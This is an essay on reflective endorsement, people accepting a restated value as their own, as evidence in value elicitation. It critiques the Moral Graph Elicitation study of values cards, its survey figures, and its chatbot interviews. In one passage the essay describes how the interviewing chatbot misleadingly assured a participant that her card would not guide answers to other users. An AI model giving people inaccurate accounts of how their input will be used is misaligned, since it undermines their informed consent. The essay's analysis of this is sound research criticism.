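# Reflective endorsement as a test of elicited values: what it shows when people accept a restated value as their own

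## What reflective endorsement is meant to test

Reflective endorsement is a person's agreement, after thinking it over, that a stated value is theirs and that they stand behind it. Some methods of finding out what people value depend on it. An interviewer, such as a therapist, researcher or chatbot, puts into words a value the person seems to hold, then revises the wording until the person agrees that it captures what motivates them. The interviewer treats this agreement as verification. Therapists and social researchers have long checked their understanding in roughly this way. Some AI researchers now do the same, because they want AI systems to act on what people care about and need to find out what that is.

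In an invented example, an interviewer asks Maya how a chatbot should answer a woman who is thinking of moving her father into a care home. He has dementia and would rather stay where he is. "It should tell her not to," Maya says. "You don't put your parents away." The interviewer asks whether she has faced anything like it, and what she paid attention to at the time. Maya describes her grandmother's last year, in a house full of relatives who hardly ever sat with her. "So you value keeping a family under one roof," the interviewer says. Maya shakes her head. "She had a roof. I mean that somebody who knows you should be paying attention to you." The interviewer tries again. "When people can no longer speak up for themselves, someone who knows them should stay close and notice how they are." Maya thinks about it and says yes, that's what she means.

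The exchange begins with a prompt, a concrete case on which Maya has an opinion. The interviewer's questions then lead from that opinion to something she has lived through. Next, the interviewer offers a restatement of the value she seems to hold, which she may accept, correct or reject. Her correction matters because the house where nobody sat with her grandmother would have satisfied the first wording. She accepts the second wording, and this is the stopping point, where the interviewer asks nothing more and writes the value down.

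Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) report in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* that people who are simply asked for their values usually talk about goals, norms, rules or slogans. They built a chatbot that interviews people to get past those answers. It can ask what the person pays attention to when choosing by the value, or what good thing a rule is meant to make possible. It can also ask for a story from the person's own life or, if none comes to mind, about someone the person admires and what that role model would pay attention to. The chatbot then checks that the answers matter to the person as more than means to an end, and writes them up as a short "values card", which the person can edit until satisfied.

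That check follows from a definition that Klingefjord and his co-authors take from the philosopher Charles Taylor, in which values are criteria that people use in making choices and that are not merely instrumental. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a dear friend wants a place that is open and that allows the closeness they value in the friendship. Only the second criterion is a value, since opening hours have no bearing on anything the person wants to honour or cherish.

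### What a recorded preference leaves out

AI developers mostly collect simpler information through preference capture, which means recording which option a person picks or ranks higher without asking what the choice was for. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, raters compare a chatbot's possible replies, a second model learns to predict which reply they will favour, and the developers train the chatbot to score well by that prediction. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) describes this use of preferences in place of values as the dominant technical paradigm in the field.

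Suppose Maya had been a rater comparing two replies to the woman with the ailing father. Reply A encourages her to keep him at home and suggests help she could hire. Reply B explains how to choose a good care home. Maya picks A because she assumes someone who knows him will be near if he stays at home. Priya picks A because she thinks children owe their parents the care they once received. Tom picks A because the father has said he wants to stay at home, and Tom thinks a man's wishes about where he lives should count even when his memory is failing. The developers get the same record from all three raters, even though their reasons differ.

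In a slightly different case, the daughter works nights and sleeps through much of the day, so her father is mostly alone. The care home is on his old street, and two of its nurses have known him for years. Maya now picks reply B, because the same value leads her to the opposite choice. Priya may well stay with A, and Tom will too as long as the father wants to remain at home. A system that had learned only that all three prefer the reply about staying home would predict Maya's choice incorrectly.

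The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives a simpler example. Erna is a guest at dinner, and the fruit basket holds one last apple. She would like it, but out of politeness she takes nothing. Had the basket also held an orange, she would have taken the apple. Adding an orange that she does not want reverses her choice between the apple and nothing. This breaks a standard rule of consistent choice, under which an option chosen from a larger set should also be chosen from any smaller set that contains it. Yet her choices stop looking inconsistent once we know that she is being polite. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), the economist Amartya Sen argued more generally that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

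Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, put the trouble down to the thinness of the concept. Mathematically a preference is an ordering of two options, and the ordering contains no reasons. Many learning systems go from choices to preferences with a model called Boltzmann rationality, which sets the probability of a choice c as

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

Here E[U(c)] is the utility the person expects from c, and β measures how reliably they pick the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they get closer to always choosing the best option. If we fit this model to Maya's, Priya's and Tom's first choices, it gives reply A a higher utility than reply B for each of them. Even a longer record of choices can fit more than one utility function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention a shopper who buys ten apples and then two oranges. A preference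 for apples over oranges would explain the purchases, but so would a degenerate utility function that assigns a value of one to exactly that sequence.

A defender of preference capture could fairly reply that the night-shift case separated Maya from the other two without any interview. With enough well-chosen situations, an observer might work out a person's values from choices alone, without having to trust anyone's account of themselves. But it is hard to know which situations to choose without already having some idea of the values in play. The ratings can also be poor. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives an example from PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot replies, in which one annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Other ratings in the collection look like judgements that people made up on the spot, using whichever criterion happened to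 be salient. The worry about made-up judgements also applies to interviews, because the interviewer's questions help determine what is salient.

A stated preference is the option a person says they favour, while a revealed preference is the one an observer infers from their choices. In *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, Stafford imagines talking about his taste in music while a friend opens Stafford's Spotify account and finds 847 hours of Taylor Swift in the past year.

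Maya's "yes" is closer to the first of these, though it concerns a criterion for choosing rather than a particular option. How strong it is as evidence depends on how one interprets what people say about themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that one can treat an answer as behaviour, like a purchase, or as an introspective report from someone with privileged access to their own mind. An interviewer who takes "that's it" as verification is treating it as an introspective report, perhaps without noticing.

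### Three claims behind one "yes"

Users of the procedure can draw at least three conclusions from an acceptance, and each needs its own evidence.

The fidelity claim is that the restatement matches what the person said and meant. A transcript is good evidence of what was said. Independent readers could compare Maya's words with the interviewer's and would probably reject "under one roof" at once. Maya is the best witness to what she meant, so her acceptance counts most here. Her objection to a wording that missed her meaning gives her acceptance more weight than it would have if she had agreed to everything.

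The motivation claim is that the restated value guides the person's choices. If Maya accepts this claim, she is describing the causes of her own behaviour, and sincere people can be mistaken about those. The evidence has to come from choices, made before or after the interview, where the competing values would lead her to act differently. Her first pick between the replies is not useful, because Priya's value and Tom's would have led to the same pick. The night-shift case is informative, and so is whether Maya visits the relatives who can no longer ask her to.

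Klingefjord and colleagues argue that their interviews also reveal motivation. They ask people what they attend to when they choose, and they think that only someone who regularly acts on a value becomes familiar with its path of attention, which makes such a value somewhat harder to fabricate than a slogan. The argument has some force, since Maya's detail about the full house does sound like something she noticed for herself. But one of the chatbot's four strategies is to ask about a person the interviewee admires, and an interviewee can describe in detail what a devoted aunt pays attention to without ever having behaved like her.

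The authority claim is that the endorsement entitles others to treat the value as the person's own and to act on it. No record of choices could settle this, since it is partly a moral question. The relevant facts are whether Maya knew what the interviewer would do with her answer, whether she could have refused, and whether she can withdraw her agreement. Agreeing that a sentence describes her is a smaller commitment than agreeing that a chatbot should use it to advise strangers about their fathers. The strangers also have a stake. Klingefjord and colleagues hold that a model is legitimate only if the people it affects recognise and endorse the values behind it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want all the relevant stakeholders to negotiate the standards an AI system follows, and on that view one person's endorsement is at most a contribution to the negotiation.

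The use of "reflective endorsement" in moral philosophy bears more on authority than on the other two. In *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard (1992) used the phrase for a test that an impulse must pass before a person adopts it as a reason for action. Byrd summarises the steps as calling a belief into question, reflecting on what to do, and then endorsing an action. In a passage on Kant quoted by Philosophy News, Korsgaard writes that this "is not the test of knowledge or truth". So an impulse could pass even if the person had discovered nothing about what moved them before. That possibility matters to theories of what makes a desire one's own.

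In most cases, one of these claims can be true while another is false. Maya may have meant what she said and still never visit anyone. An interviewer may correctly guess that she fears a lonely old age herself, even though she hasn't said so and would reject that wording. A person may also ask others to hold them to a value they mostly fail to live by, in which case the value has some authority for them but does little to motivate them.

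### What an acceptance is worth

For fidelity and motivation one can ask how far an acceptance should raise our confidence that the restatement is right. Bayes' theorem gives the answer:

P(right given accepted) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Here p is the probability, before the person responds, that the restatement describes their value correctly. People accept correct restatements at rate a and incorrect ones at rate b. Accepting an incorrect restatement is called a false acceptance.

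The share of accepted restatements that are right depends heavily on b, as an invented example shows. Suppose 600 of 1,000 restatements are right, so p = 0.6, and people accept 95% of those, or 570. If they also accept 80% of the 400 wrong ones, or 320, then 570 of the 890 accepted restatements are right. That is 64%, only slightly better than the initial 60%. If they accept only 20% of the wrong ones, or 80, then 570 of the 650 accepted restatements are right, or 88%.

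The first interview has the higher overall acceptance rate, 89% against 65%, and it is the worse test. An investigator usually sees only that overall rate, and very different interviews can produce the same one. All the figures in this table are invented:

| Prior p | Accepts right ones (a) | Accepts wrong ones (b) | Overall acceptance | P(right given accepted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 89% | 64% |
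| 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 65% | 88% |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 89% | 96% |
| 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 89% | 32% |

If 89% of people accept their restatements, nearly all of those acceptances could be right, but two thirds of them could also be wrong. A high acceptance rate is little evidence that the restatements are right until someone has measured how often people accept wrong ones.

Medicine uses the same formula under other names. *Interpreting PPV and NPV of Diagnostic Tests with Uncertain Prevalence* derives the chance that a person who tests positive has the disease from its prevalence (p here), the test's sensitivity (a) and its specificity (1 − b). Some tests have both a high a and a high b. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* discusses one with a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 16%, so it is positive for 84 of every 100 people without the disease. With a prior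 of 0.6, a person who tested positive would have a 64% chance of having the disease, the same figure as for an acceptance in the first row of the table.

How much an endorsement shows also depends on how likely the restatement was to be correct before the person responded. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* gives the example of a test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. If half the population has the condition, 82% of positive results are correct, but that falls to 19% if 5% has it. In a value interview, prevalence corresponds to the interviewer's skill at guessing, so the same person's endorsement is weaker evidence after a careless restatement than after a careful one.

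All three quantities also depend on what "right" means. People may readily reject a wording that distorts what they said, but often accept one that matches what they said and has little to do with how they act. Then b is low for fidelity and high for motivation, and a single "yes" could mean an 88% probability that the wording is faithful and a 64% probability that it describes what motivates them.

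The stopping point affects b too. Suppose a person accepts any given wrong wording 40% of the time, and the interviewer will offer up to three wordings. If all three are wrong and the responses are independent, the chance that the person accepts one of them is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. An interviewer who revises until the person agrees will therefore collect many agreements even if the wordings don't improve. If they do improve, as they did with Maya, p rises along with b. An investigator can't tell from the final acceptance rate alone whether the wordings improved.

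To measure a and b, an investigator has to know independently which restatements are right. Medical researchers compare a test with a reference standard, though *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* notes that people have doubts even about those standards. Values have no such standard. But b is easier to measure than a, because the investigator can produce wrong restatements on purpose. A decoy is a restatement, known to be wrong or written for someone else, that the investigator shows people to see whether they reject it.

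Decoys can make the estimate of b too high or too low. It can be too high because people share values, so a decoy written for someone else may happen to fit, and accepting it is then not a mistake. If a quarter of the decoys fit by accident, a is 0.95 and people accept 40% of all the decoys, the true b is about 0.22, not 0.40 (these numbers are also invented). The estimate can be too low because a stranger's value is often easy to reject, whereas an interviewer's real mistakes tend to be near misses built from the person's own words. "Keeping a family under one roof" was that kind of mistake, and a less attentive Maya might have accepted it while rejecting every decoy.

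## Moral Graph Elicitation: 500 Americans and their values cards

The chatbot that writes values cards is one part of a procedure that Klingefjord and colleagues call Moral Graph Elicitation. They built it at the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research group, with a grant from OpenAI, and tried it on 500 Americans in 2023. It is the most fully developed version of endorsement as a test, because they defined what they were looking for, published a complete interview, and asked participants afterwards whether the result fitted them.

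The sample came from Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in studies, and resembled the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might put to ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl says she is considering an abortion and asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks how to deal with a ten-year-old who refuses to do his homework and spends all his time at the computer. The third was about the weapons the 6 January rioters used. The participant then told a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4 what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. The median participant took 15 minutes to finish, including some voting at the end.

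### What counts as a value

The paper's definition of a value builds on research into how people search through options one at a time. At each step a person keeps or drops an option by some criterion, so what they look at along the way indicates which criteria they are using. Each of these criteria is called an attentional policy. A policy is constitutive, and not merely instrumental, if the person regards attending to that criterion as part of living well. The paper defines a value as a set of constitutive attentional policies that people often use together in the same sort of choice.

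This is much narrower than the everyday use of the word. In the paper, "honesty" splits into several values once people explain what they pay attention to when they are being honest. One card is about noticing doubts that come from the limits of one's own methods. Another is about phrasing things precisely, so that the other person can respond to what one meant. On a third card, the person watches for bodily sensations of openness or constriction that show whether they fully endorse what they are saying. Two people who both say they value honesty can have cards with little in common. A list like this also gives a human or machine rater something definite to check a chatbot's answer against.

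The format also excludes statements like "Abortion is murder", which is not a criterion for choosing between options. The authors class it as an ideological statement, one that aims to justify one social order over another. They think people often adopt such statements because of an underlying value, and the interview is meant to find that value. Someone who would send the girl to her religious leader may care that she has wise and experienced people to talk to.

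But a rule can lack an underlying value. Edelman and Klingefjord concede this in a footnote to their first report on the trial, the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* (2023), and add that the chatbot then "tends to find something else that really matters to the user". The participant may sincerely accept the resulting card, but it would not explain the opinion that started the interview.

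### How the chatbot gets there

The chatbot usually starts by asking what the participant pays attention to when choosing. If the participant runs out of answers, it asks about the good behind a rule, personal stories and role models. If this works, a participant who began with "pro-choice" ends up naming something like whether they can encourage the girl to make her own choice without imposing any other agenda.

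Once the chatbot has checked that the policies are constitutive, a separate prompt turns them into a card. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Our Tech* says the chatbot also double-checks that it isn't "incepting values in people's minds" or finding a value that merely sounds good. The chatbot can only do this by asking more questions, so the safeguard depends on participants noticing when a suggestion isn't theirs and objecting to it. The transcript in the paper's appendix shows one participant doing this.

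### "Religious Adherence"

The transcript is a hard case, and the paper deserves credit for printing it. A prompt was used to score every opening message for how ideological it was, and this participant's message scored highest among the answers about abortion. The participant writes that the girl should do what Jesus would want and not have the abortion, because life is sacred to God, the baby has a soul, and abortion would be murder.

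The chatbot restates this as valuing life as sacred and acting in line with religious teachings, and asks for a personal story. She replies with the commandment against killing. It asks again, this time for a difficult decision that her faith guided. She says that in college, when she was already a Christian, she once thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion because she was "more concerned about myself".

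So the participant describes only one decision in the interview, and her faith did not guide it. Klingefjord and colleagues think cards are hard to fabricate because people learn what to attend to by acting on a value, but she describes how she would have acted against hers. She may well live by her faith now. She says she has matured in it and changed her mind about being pro-choice, but she mentions no later decision that would show this.

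Next the chatbot asks what she pays attention to when she looks back. She mentions thinking of how others would feel, remembers how scared and worried she was, and says she had not fully considered the outcome of her actions. The chatbot replies that when she makes decisions, she attends to her fear and worry, considers the feelings of others, and reflects on the full outcomes of her actions. The last item presents something she regretted not doing as something she usually does, but she doesn't correct it. She adds that all this helps if she remembers to look to the Bible. The chatbot asks whether consulting the Bible makes her feel more confident in her decisions and more aligned with her values, and she says yes to both, more or less in its words. If this exchange was the check that her policies are constitutive, it was a weak one. Few believers would have said no, and feeling more confident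 is a benefit of consulting the Bible, so if anything her answer makes the practice sound instrumental.

The resulting card is titled "Religious Adherence", and its summary is that ChatGPT should help the user adhere to their religious beliefs. Below that, it lists situations where the user's beliefs guide their decisions; feelings of loyalty and blessing; actions that align with the beliefs; and the consequences of not adhering to them. Most of these items restate the title. The card leaves out other people's feelings, which she had brought up herself, and includes loyalty and blessing, which she had not mentioned.

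When asked whether the card is accurate, she answers "Yes exactly", but adds the condition that the person must be a Christian. She says other religions are false, so encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to keep to theirs would violate her own faith. Her condition substantially corrects the card, which says a good answer helps people stay true to whatever religion they have. She cares that people follow the religion she believes to be true. The two values lead to the same answer for the Christian girl but opposite answers for a Muslim one. The card is a near miss of the "under one roof" kind, because it fits the case they had been discussing but not the next one.

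This participant gets an explanation instead of the new wording Maya got when she corrected her interviewer. The chatbot tells her that the card is specific to her values and "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users", and that ChatGPT would respect other people's beliefs according to their own values. It asks whether she would be satisfied with the card as it is, and she says no, because she cannot encourage anyone to follow a false God. The chatbot doesn't change the card, but asks whether it is accurate if they focus on her own interactions with ChatGPT. "Yes but only with fellow Christians," she replies. The chatbot thanks her for submitting her value, and the interview ends.

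On a fair reading, she endorsed the claim that ChatGPT should help Christians adhere to Christianity. The card says that it should help users adhere to their religious beliefs, and the transcript contains no amended version, so her condition appears only in the conversation. The card's setting makes up for this only partly, at best. The authors collected the card for a question from a Christian girl, and their method ties values to contexts, but those contexts are short phrases such as "when advising someone in distress", which don't mention anyone's religion. The authors also want cards to carry over to situations that nobody asked about.

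The chatbot's reassurance about how the card would be used was misleading. According to the Meaning Alignment Institute, the aim was to fine-tune a single model for Republicans, Democrats and people across cultures. A card that did well in the voting could therefore have shaped ChatGPT's answers to Muslims and Buddhists, which was her whole objection. She agreed to submit the card after hearing that reassurance, which weakens any claim to act on her authority, even if the card described her perfectly.

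Klingefjord and colleagues consider the interview a success because it gathered her constitutive attentional policies and the card was already a substantial reduction in ideology. They are right about the reduction, but it conflicted with restating her value faithfully, because the exclusive claim was part of what she valued. She was able to say no to the chatbot, and did, which also counts in the method's favour. Since they chose the interview with the most extreme opening, we can't infer from it how often a condition was lost in the other 499.

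### What the survey figures measure

The paper reports that 97% of participants got as far as a values card, including people who began with slogans. This completion rate shows that the chatbot can nearly always produce a card and finish the interview, but an interview like the one above counts towards it as much as one in which the participant agreed without reservation.

The main figure for endorsement is 89.1%, the share of participants who, according to the abstract, felt well represented by the process. They answered a survey afterwards on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 and 5 counted as agreement. The most relevant survey question quoted in the paper is "Did the values you submitted and voted for express what you care about?" It asks about two things at once, so someone might answer yes mainly because they liked the values they had voted for, which other people had supplied. It is also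 rather easy to agree with, because most of us care about many things, and a card can express one of them without being the value behind our opinion about the girl or the homework. I could care about honesty and about my children's curiosity, and agree that either card expressed what I care about. A high score is therefore decent evidence that few people felt misrepresented, but weaker evidence that each card was the right one for its owner.

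The researchers also checked whether participants who opened with ideological messages were less happy with the result. They sorted the opening messages into three groups, from not ideological to very ideological, compared the groups' average answers to the same survey question, and found no correlation. This counts against their worry that strongly ideological participants might see the process as a dishonest attempt to convert them. It is less clear what the finding implies about accuracy. The chatbot has to move further from the opening message when that message is a slogan, so one would expect more misfitting cards in the very ideological group, and somewhat lower ratings if people noticed. Similar ratings across the groups could mean that the cards fitted everyone equally well, or that participants gave high ratings whether the cards fitted or not.

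For comparison, the researchers ran two studies on Pol.is, a platform where people submit short statements and vote on each other's. Each had 300 participants, again representative of the US. One repeated an earlier exercise in which Anthropic had gathered rules for a chatbot from the public, using the same question and the first 25 of its starting statements. The other asked about the Christian girl and started with 25 opening messages from the chatbot interviews. Moral Graph Elicitation scored higher on every question the researchers considered relevant, including whether people felt their contributions captured what they cared about.

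That comparison is fair and useful for choosing between two ways of consulting the public, but it can't show that the cards are accurate, because the two experiences differ in too many ways. One group had a patient interviewer who asked about their lives and wrote a card for them, while the other voted on strangers' one-line comments. People might feel better represented after the interview even if the card were mediocre. A closer control would give everyone the same interview and then show some people a card based on someone else's answers.

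In the first report, Edelman and Klingefjord make the stronger claim that participants thought the cards represented what they care about even better than their own first responses did. This at least compares two texts, but the first response was a quick reply to a stranger's question and the card came after a long conversation, so the card would have an advantage even if it were only roughly right. The Meaning Alignment Institute also reports that 71% said the process had clarified their thinking. The survey doesn't show whether participants might mean that they now see a value they already had more clearly or that they settled on one during the conversation.

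### Four versions of the 89%

A second figure, 89% without the decimal, comes from the voting stage. After the interview, participants read three short stories by GPT-4, each about someone who used to choose by one values card and now chooses by another. In one, a person worn out by routines and discipline talks with a friend about astronomy and finds that curiosity drives them further. Participants said whether the person in the story had become wiser. The moral graph is a network of 85 values and 100 arrows. An arrow runs from the first value to the second where most voters agreed that the person had become wiser.

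Participants then saw their own value beside two of its neighbours in the graph, one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and were asked whether their value had ended up in a fair position. According to the results section, 89% agreed that it had. The 89% figure appears elsewhere with other meanings, and *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by a group that includes all three original authors, gives yet another version.

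| Where the 89% appears | What participants are said to have agreed to |
|---|---|
| Klingefjord and colleagues, results | Their own value ended up in a fair position in the graph |
| Same paper, abstract | The final moral graph was fair, even if their value wasn't voted the wisest |
| Same paper, appendix A.4 | They endorse the winning, "wiser" value ahead of their own |
| Edelman and colleagues | Both the process and the output were fair |

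The version in appendix A.4 is by far the strongest, and it covers a different group, only those participants whose value had been judged less wise. It cites the results section as its source, so the question participants answered was probably the one about a fair position. Someone can agree that their value is in a fair position and still prefer it. The participant in the transcript could think it fair that other voters had placed "Religious Adherence" below "Faith-anchored personal growth", the winning card in that part of the graph, while believing that those voters were mistaken.

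The difference matters because the paper draws two conclusions that rely on the stronger version and that a judgement about fair placement doesn't support. The first, in the appendix, is that most people who began with an ideological response were impressed by the winning value as well as by their own card. The second, in the discussion, is that participants "retroactively endorsed" values wiser than theirs. The paper takes this as a sign that humans could check the moral reasoning of a much more capable AI system.

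The stories are another reason for caution, because the researchers wrote the prompts so that each story would suggest a gain in wisdom. The paper lists model bias among its limitations and says that more work is needed to find out how far a convincing story can sway people. A simple first step would be to tell half of the voters the same story in reverse, in which someone tires of chasing their curiosity and discovers discipline.

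### Cards first written for someone else

Many participants never saw the card that the chatbot had written for them. To identify when two people shared a value, the software kept a pool of existing cards, which was empty at the start. When an interview produced a new card, the software searched the pool for cards with similar attentional policies, and a prompt then checked whether any of them expressed the same value. As written, the criteria were strict: someone following either card would have to pay attention to exactly the same things, and a person who had articulated one would have to feel that the other fully captured what they cared about. If a card met these criteria, the participant saw it instead of the new one and said how well it represented them. If none did, the new card joined the pool.

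This must have happened often, because about 485 people reached a card and the final graph has 85 values. If those 85 were the entire pool, about 400 participants, or four in five, received a card that came from someone else's interview. The real number could be lower, since some cards may have dropped out before the final graph.

The paper reports that 95% of participants felt their matched card represented them well, and suggests that some adjustments could raise this to 99%. It treats the result as confirmation that the matching works. That is plausible, since hundreds of people discussing only three questions may well have arrived at a few dozen values. Among the 60 participants who mentioned having had or considered an abortion, the interviews produced 20 distinct values, and 22% of those conversations led to one of them, "Informed Autonomy".

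The other reading is that people don't distinguish much between cards that fit and cards that don't. Two invented cases would both produce 95% acceptance. In the first, the matching prompt finds a fitting card 95% of the time, and participants accept those cards and reject the rest. In the second, it finds a fitting card only half the time, and participants accept all of the fitting cards and 90% of the others. We can't tell from the reported figure which case is closer to the truth, because nobody measured how people respond to a bad match.

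It would also help to know how people rated the cards the chatbot wrote specifically for them. If shared cards did as well as personal ones, the matching might be excellent or the cards might be interchangeable. If shared cards did worse, we would know that participants could tell the difference. The chatbot's introduction to the card could matter too. In the transcript, it calls "Religious Adherence" an attempt to capture what the participant has shared. If it introduced shared cards in a similar way, people were judging a text they believed was about them.

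A second result leaves the same ambiguity. In an extra step, participants saw cards written for the question they had chosen, mixed with cards from the other two questions, and selected those they thought would be wise to apply to their own question. They selected cards from their own question 38.2% of the time and cards from the other questions 38.3% of the time. The paper concludes that the values generalise, reasoning that if cards were tied to particular situations, people would have picked only those written for their own question.

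Perhaps the same values do apply to all three questions. Someone who wants ChatGPT to help a frightened girl think for herself may want the same for an exasperated parent, and that value isn't vague. But when the question was how to advise a girl considering an abortion, cards from interviews about the weapons at a riot did as well, on average, as cards from interviews about abortion. Very general cards would produce the same result. Moral Graph Elicitation is also meant to produce fine-grained values with clear implications for particular situations, and cards that fit all three questions equally well seem to carry little information about any of them. A defender of the method could reply that the graph supplies this information, because each arrow belongs to a context. That is reasonable, but it puts the detail in the arrows, whereas participants endorsed the cards in their interviews.

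The way the software chose the cards makes the result even harder to interpret. It took the most popular and the newest cards, ranked them by similarity to the participant's own value, and showed the top six. So a card from another question appeared only if it resembled what the participant had said. We don't learn how people would have treated a card on a very different theme, where rejection would be most informative.

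Participants left more than 60% of these cards unselected, so they were not simply approving whatever they saw. This contrasts oddly with the 95%, where people turned down almost none of the cards, since the cards were close to their own value in both cases. Part of the explanation must be that a matched card had also passed the strict prompt, and that "is this wise here?" is a different question from "does this represent you?" But choosing from a list of six also differs from judging one card that a friendly interviewer presents as one's own. If that accounts for much of the gap, showing people several cards at the end of an interview would make their endorsement more informative.

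### What the authors left untested

Klingefjord and colleagues report no test with decoy cards. They also did not interview anyone a second time to see whether the same value came up again, or follow participants to see whether they acted on their cards. A decoy test would have been easy to run, since they had a pool of 85 cards and software that could measure how similar any two were. Showing one participant in ten a card fairly unlike their own, presented in the usual way, would have given a first estimate of how often people accept a wrong restatement. Varying how much the card differed would have shown how wrong a card must be before people object.

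The paper acknowledges other limits. Its sample was American, and it leaves open how the method would work in countries with very different cultures, such as Nigeria or China. It predicts that the method will have no answer where a conflict is really about who wins and who loses. It claims robustness only against well-meaning participants who repeat a slogan they have picked up, and leaves malicious ones for later work. It also notes that participants were asked which values they themselves would use in responding, while the values are meant for a language model, and that the best values for the two may differ. A person might want a friend to share her faith with the girl but want a chatbot to keep quiet about religion, in which case her card would be a poor instruction for ChatGPT even though it described her well.

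In the first report, Edelman and Klingefjord warned that survey participants had judged only the process, without using any model trained on the graph. They expected satisfaction to fall once the graph had consequences that some people disagreed with. This is a good reason not to treat the 89.1% as consent to whatever a trained model would do.

### From interviews to "thick models of value"

The original plan was to go from three questions to a hundred, with participants from around the world, and then train a model on the result. The follow-up moved towards generated data instead. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Research Applications*, in a copy from January 2025, lists a large "synthetic" moral graph for fine-tuning an open-source model as funded and in progress. Klingefjord, in *Wise AI*, raised $5,550 for the synthetic data. A synthetic graph may be useful for training, but if a model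 writes the cards, no interviewee accepts or rejects them, so endorsement can't be tested until someone shows the cards to people.

The most developed later statement is *Full-Stack Alignment*, from December 2025. Edelman and colleagues argue that AI systems and the institutions around them, such as companies and markets, should be aligned simultaneously with what people value. For this they want "thick models of value", structured representations that limit what can count as a value and keep some record of why it matters. Values cards are one of their main examples. They contrast such models with preferences, which contain no reasons, and with free text such as a list of principles for a chatbot, which anyone can fill with slogans.

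One of their objections to free text applies directly to the interviews. They write that when a text comes out of a long dialogue between a user and an AI system, it is hard to separate what users would have reported themselves from suggestions they simply accept. A satisfied user may have been understood or subtly manipulated, "with no clear way to tell the difference". They treat structure as a large part of the remedy. Structure does help against slogans, since a card has to list things that one could pay attention to, but it can't show whose value the card contains. "Feelings of loyalty and blessing" is in the right format, yet as far as one can tell from the transcript, it was a suggestion the participant simply accepted.

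Edelman and colleagues also describe the interviews' findings in a way that the published transcript doesn't support. They write that people who at first wanted an answer like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" turned out on reflection to attend to things like trusted mentors and the girl's personal relationship with her faith and conscience. Some participants may have, but the one in the transcript, who opened in nearly those words, mentioned neither mentors nor conscience.

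The paper contains no new interviews and describes thick models as still mostly theoretical. It leaves open how to tell genuine moral assistance from subtle manipulation, and whether values elicited as attentional policies can reliably guide AI agents in ways that users would endorse. One proposed use is an intermediary that would bargain with companies on behalf of many consumers and pay those companies according to how well the consumers flourish by their own values. Another is a personal assistant that clarifies what its user cares about and then acts on it. If a user said they wanted to live healthily, the assistant might find out that they care about vitality and joy in moving around, not about optimising their biomarkers. It would word the value, ask whether the wording was right, and advise them accordingly. A user who agreed to "vitality and joy" because it sounded nicer than "living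 longer" would then get advice based on that answer, and might have no occasion to notice the mistake.

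## Therapists and researchers who check their restatements

Carl Rogers, the American psychologist who founded client-centred therapy, put clients' feelings into words and said them back to check whether he had understood. This was usually called "reflection of feelings", a name Rogers came to dislike because teachers had turned the practice into a wooden exercise, sometimes asking trainees to pick the "correct" reflection from a multiple-choice list. In a 1986 article, excerpted in the Center for Building a Culture of Empathy's *Culture of Empathy Builder*, he wrote that each of his responses contained the unspoken question "Is this the way it is in you?" If the answer was no, he wanted to correct his perception to match the client's. He proposed calling these responses "Testing Understandings" or "Checking Perceptions".

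Maya's interviewer did much the same, but Rogers was asking for less. He wanted to know what a client was experiencing at that moment, and the client is about as well placed as anyone could be to report that. A value, by contrast, is supposed to hold across many choices, most of which don't come up in the conversation. Rogers also suggested that people in a quarrel each speak only after restating the other's last point to the other's satisfaction. Here too, a "yes" confirms only what someone meant, which is the fidelity claim.

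### How Rogers guarded against his own influence

Rogers worried early on that clients would adopt the counsellor's ideas. *Behind the Mirror* (Arnold, 2014) traces his thinking from 1942, when he set two limits on restatements. The counsellor could use only what the client had already said, and could clarify only insights the client had already had. Otherwise, Rogers feared, clients would accept a restatement because of the counsellor's "persuasive powers".

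Those limits are hard to keep. Arnold mentions an example from a 1946 book by Rogers and his student Wallen, in which a client feels that his wife is inconsiderate and the suggested reflection is "You feel that she is pretty selfish." "Selfish" is harsher than "inconsiderate" and more clearly a judgment of her character. A husband in the middle of a complaint might well accept it without noticing the difference.

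By 1986 Rogers relied on a different safeguard. Arnold reads him as requiring the therapist, with every reflection, to implicitly ask whether it was accurate and invite the client to help correct it. Rogers had also come to think that therapists at their best could voice meanings just below the client's awareness, which the 1942 limits would have ruled out. The therapist could therefore say more, but protection against error depended on the client's willingness to object, and a distressed client who admires the therapist may be reluctant to do so.

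Therapy can tolerate clients sometimes accepting inaccurate restatements, partly because checking has a second purpose. Wilkins describes checking perceptions as the main way person-centred therapists let clients perceive their empathy. A roughly accurate restatement can achieve that, and the therapist can usually improve it in a later session. Rogers and his co-author Richard Farson also thought that being listened to in this way changes people's basic values. If so, a client could truthfully accept a restatement at the end of a session that was not true of them at the start.

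### What Freud would count as a yes

In *Constructions in Analysis*, Freud (1937) answered a critic who had accused analysts of playing "heads I win, tails you lose". The critic said that analysts take an interpretation to be right if the patient agrees with it, and still take it to be right if the patient disagrees, because they call the disagreement resistance.

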